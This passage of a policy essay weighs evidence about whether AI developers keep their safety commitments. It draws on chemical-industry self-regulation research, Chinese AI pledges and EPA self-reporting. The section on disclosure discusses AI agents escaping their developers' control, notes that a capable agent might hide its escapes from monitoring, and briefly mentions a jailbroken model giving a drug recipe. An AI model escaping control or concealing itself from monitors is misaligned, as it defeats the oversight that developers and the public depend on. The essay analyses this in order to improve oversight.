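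King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether the code worked, using the reports of toxic chemical releases that American factories above a certain size have had to file with the government since 1987. The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, and 130 of the companies were members in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's releases with those expected from a plant of its size in the same line of business.

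Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong, as one would expect of companies with a reputation to protect, but so were companies that polluted more than their size and business predicted. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and in some tests they improved more slowly. Total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have advertised great progress since joining. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace.

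The evidence that the code didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, though that test was weak because few companies joined or left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully than others.

Later research makes the pollution result look worse. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that joining raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year.

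The same researchers found that the code did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) gives a main estimate of a 69% drop, or about three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. A different method gave a much smaller drop, of 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still save $180 million a year. Perhaps companies took the safety rules more seriously because an explosion destroys their own equipment, while much of the cost of pollution falls on the neighbors. If AI developers are similar, they will more reliably keep promises that also protect themselves, such as guarding model weights from thieves, than promises that mostly protect strangers.

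After the criticism, the association replaced its codes with what it called "a modernized management system" and a security program with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005, members had to get outside certification. King thought the reforms were working, and in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites evidence that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

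Two studies of the certification rule itself are less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the program between 1996 and 2010 and found that the rule had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that a certifier can confirm that a company has the required procedures without checking whether it pollutes less. Gallagher makes a similar objection to auditing AI developers against rules they wrote themselves.

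The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that the association's members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017, but it gives no figure for comparable companies outside the program.

Expulsion may work better than certification. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Nash, 2003) compared four trade association programs, using data on more than 4,000 American companies. At least one program attracted the more polluting companies and another attracted the cleaner ones. The programs that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members who broke the rules. With only four programs, Lenox and Nash couldn't be sure that expulsion explained the difference, but the example of the 100 developers would lead us to expect that it did.

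King and Lenox also point to the nuclear power industry's safety institute, which the political scientist Joseph Rees considered highly successful. The institute had few members, who didn't compete much, and it twice gave its assessments to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. AI has few frontier developers too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

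### What Chinese developers promised

A signature does little to identify a careful developer when almost all developers have signed, as in China. In December 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium that China's industry ministry guides, published safety commitments with 17 signatories, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu.

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found that some of the wording in the Chinese companies' commitments is identical to that of the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed to attack their own models to find flaws, to be open about what the models can and can't do, and to set up teams responsible for safety. They also promised to protect data and infrastructure and to take precautions with open-source releases. But unlike the Seoul commitments, the Chinese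 document doesn't ask companies to set thresholds. Singer suggests that China, which wants AI to help its economy, may have thought such limits too restrictive.

Singer counted this as progress because most companies that make powerful models had now signed one list or the other. But with so many signatories, a signature is less useful for identifying careful developers. Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba and DeepSeek all signed, and all got a D- or an F in the latest AI Safety Index.

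It isn't always clear who has signed. In July 2025 a network of Chinese AI safety institutions reissued the commitments in Shanghai, with additions on international cooperation and the risks of frontier models. Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, wrote that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. A reader called the article "highly misleading" in a comment, saying that the new document was a plan for future work that companies hadn't signed yet, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed how it was carrying out the original commitments.

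A news report by Wang (2025) for the Chinese site ITHome offers some support. It says that the network's own members launched the document and that a government think tank plans to work with the signatories later through disclosure and testing. Anyone who penalized DeepSeek for not signing might have been faulting it for its absence from a list that wasn't open.

Compliance has been poor where outsiders can check it. Elmgren and colleagues reported in October 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance elsewhere was patchy. The December 2024 commitments are harder to check because they contain no thresholds, and DeepSeek's disclosures about them are self-reported.

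China also has binding rules. Companies must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before launching it. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, describes the standards that models have had to meet since November 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least once a month. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the voluntary commitments contributed to the standards.

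These rules demand more than the pledge does, but the first risks on the list are political, such as "undermining national unity and social stability." China Media Project asked three approved chatbots to recommend cultural exchange programs for Uyghurs, an ethnic minority in western China. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's named some government-sponsored programs and some others. Some of the 31 risks match international standards, so filing is some evidence of ordinary safety. But every model legally sold in China has passed, so a foreign buyer can't use filing to identify the careful Chinese developers.

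Testing a developer's models reveals more than its published commitments do. Singer mentions that people easily got around the safeguards of an early DeepSeek model, which reportedly gave one user a recipe for methamphetamine. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own reports. It also counts more than a dozen Chinese organizations that release powerful open models, from startups to universities and large technology companies, which is a good reason not to judge them as a group. Some testing now happens in China, where in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab, working with Concordia AI, published an analysis of the frontier risks of both Chinese and foreign models.

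### The disclosure trap

Incident reports can make a careful developer look more dangerous than a careless one, even though they seem like better evidence than promises. Suppose two developers each lose control of an AI agent 40 times in a year. The careful one watches its systems closely and catches 36 of the escapes, the careless one catches 4, and both publish everything they catch. Anyone who compares the reports will think the careful developer is nine times as dangerous. If a government barred companies with more than ten incidents, it would exclude the careful developer and teach the rest to stop looking for escapes.

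OpenAI is in a similar position, since California's lawsuit relies on the company's own count of its escaped agents. Reporting escapes doesn't make OpenAI careful, but a developer that has reported none may not be monitoring its agents.

The EPA has had the same problem. Since 1995, its Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties for companies that find, promptly report and fix their own violations. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations between 1997 and 2003. Toffel and Short considered self-reporting a better signal than most, because a company has to pay for regular internal audits and risks drawing the regulator's attention. But a former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat these reports as a "red flag." One inspector said she would be less suspicious of a company that reported itself, while another said he would be more suspicious.

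Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves went on to have fewer accidental toxic releases, on average, and that regulators inspected them less. The effect was strong among facilities with clean records but did not appear among those with a history of violations. In the published version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that self-reporting companies also improved their compliance with the law, which suggests that they deserved fewer inspections.

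Companies also choose which violations to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies reported under the same policy with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The typical self-reported violation was fairly minor and more likely to involve paperwork. If an AI developer reports many small incidents, it could be a sign of honesty, or the list could distract from a serious incident that the company left out.

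An evaluator could avoid this trap by measuring how well each developer detects escapes. It could stage 50 escapes at each of the two companies without warning the staff who monitor the agents. If the careful developer catches 45 and the careless one catches 5, their detection rates are 90% and 10%. Dividing the 36 published incidents by 0.9 and the 4 by 0.1 gives an estimate of 40 real escapes at each company, most of which the careless developer missed. The method assumes that staged escapes are as hard to catch as real ones, but real ones may be harder because a capable agent might hide.

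The comparison also requires every developer to report the same kinds of incident, as chemical plants must. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs "would be almost impossible" in many industries for lack of such data, and AI is still one of those industries.

### What each kind of evidence could justify

How good the evidence has to be depends on what it is used for. Even in the case where inspectors check, about one signer in six is careless. A bank choosing a supplier could accept that, because it can test the product and cancel the contract. That rate would be much too high for deciding who gets a model that could help design a virus, because a single careless recipient could cause a disaster.

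| Evidence | How a careless developer could get around it | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|
| A signature | Sign and change nothing | Asking the company for proof |
| A published framework with specific limits | Set limits it will never reach, or rewrite them | A public ranking, or a buyer's shortlist |
| Incident records under a common rule | Avoid looking for incidents | More or fewer inspections |
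| Inspection by outsiders with access to staff and records | Withhold records, or pick a friendly inspector | Contracts, joint safety work, or access to another developer's restricted model |
| Tests of the model by outsiders | Train the model to pass | A legal ban on releasing that model |

Published frameworks are more useful than signatures because outsiders can check them, but it is harder to see whether a company follows its framework. Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) describes some frameworks as "substantially implemented" based on the companies' own survey answers.

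Inspection is the best available evidence of how a developer behaves, and it is useful for decisions about trust, such as whether to share a dangerous model. An inspector can see whether the developer ran the tests it promised and what it did with the results. Rivals that refuse to work with a developer that fails inspection must still comply with antitrust law.

A legal ban on releasing a model is better based on a test applied equally to every model than on a judgment about the developer, because a careful company can build a model that is too dangerous to release, and a careless one can build a model too weak to hurt anyone. While a company is still training and testing a model, though, the danger depends on how the company behaves, so the government would need inspections.

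Toffel and Short's results suggest a modest role for commitments in deciding whom to inspect. A regulator could inspect a developer less often if it has a clean record, reports its own incidents and has promised to keep looking for them. The same promise shouldn't reduce inspections of a developer that has already broken its own limits, as xAI did with Grok Code Fast 1. Startups have no record, so this policy would favor established companies unless the regulator inspected newcomers early and paid for the inspections.
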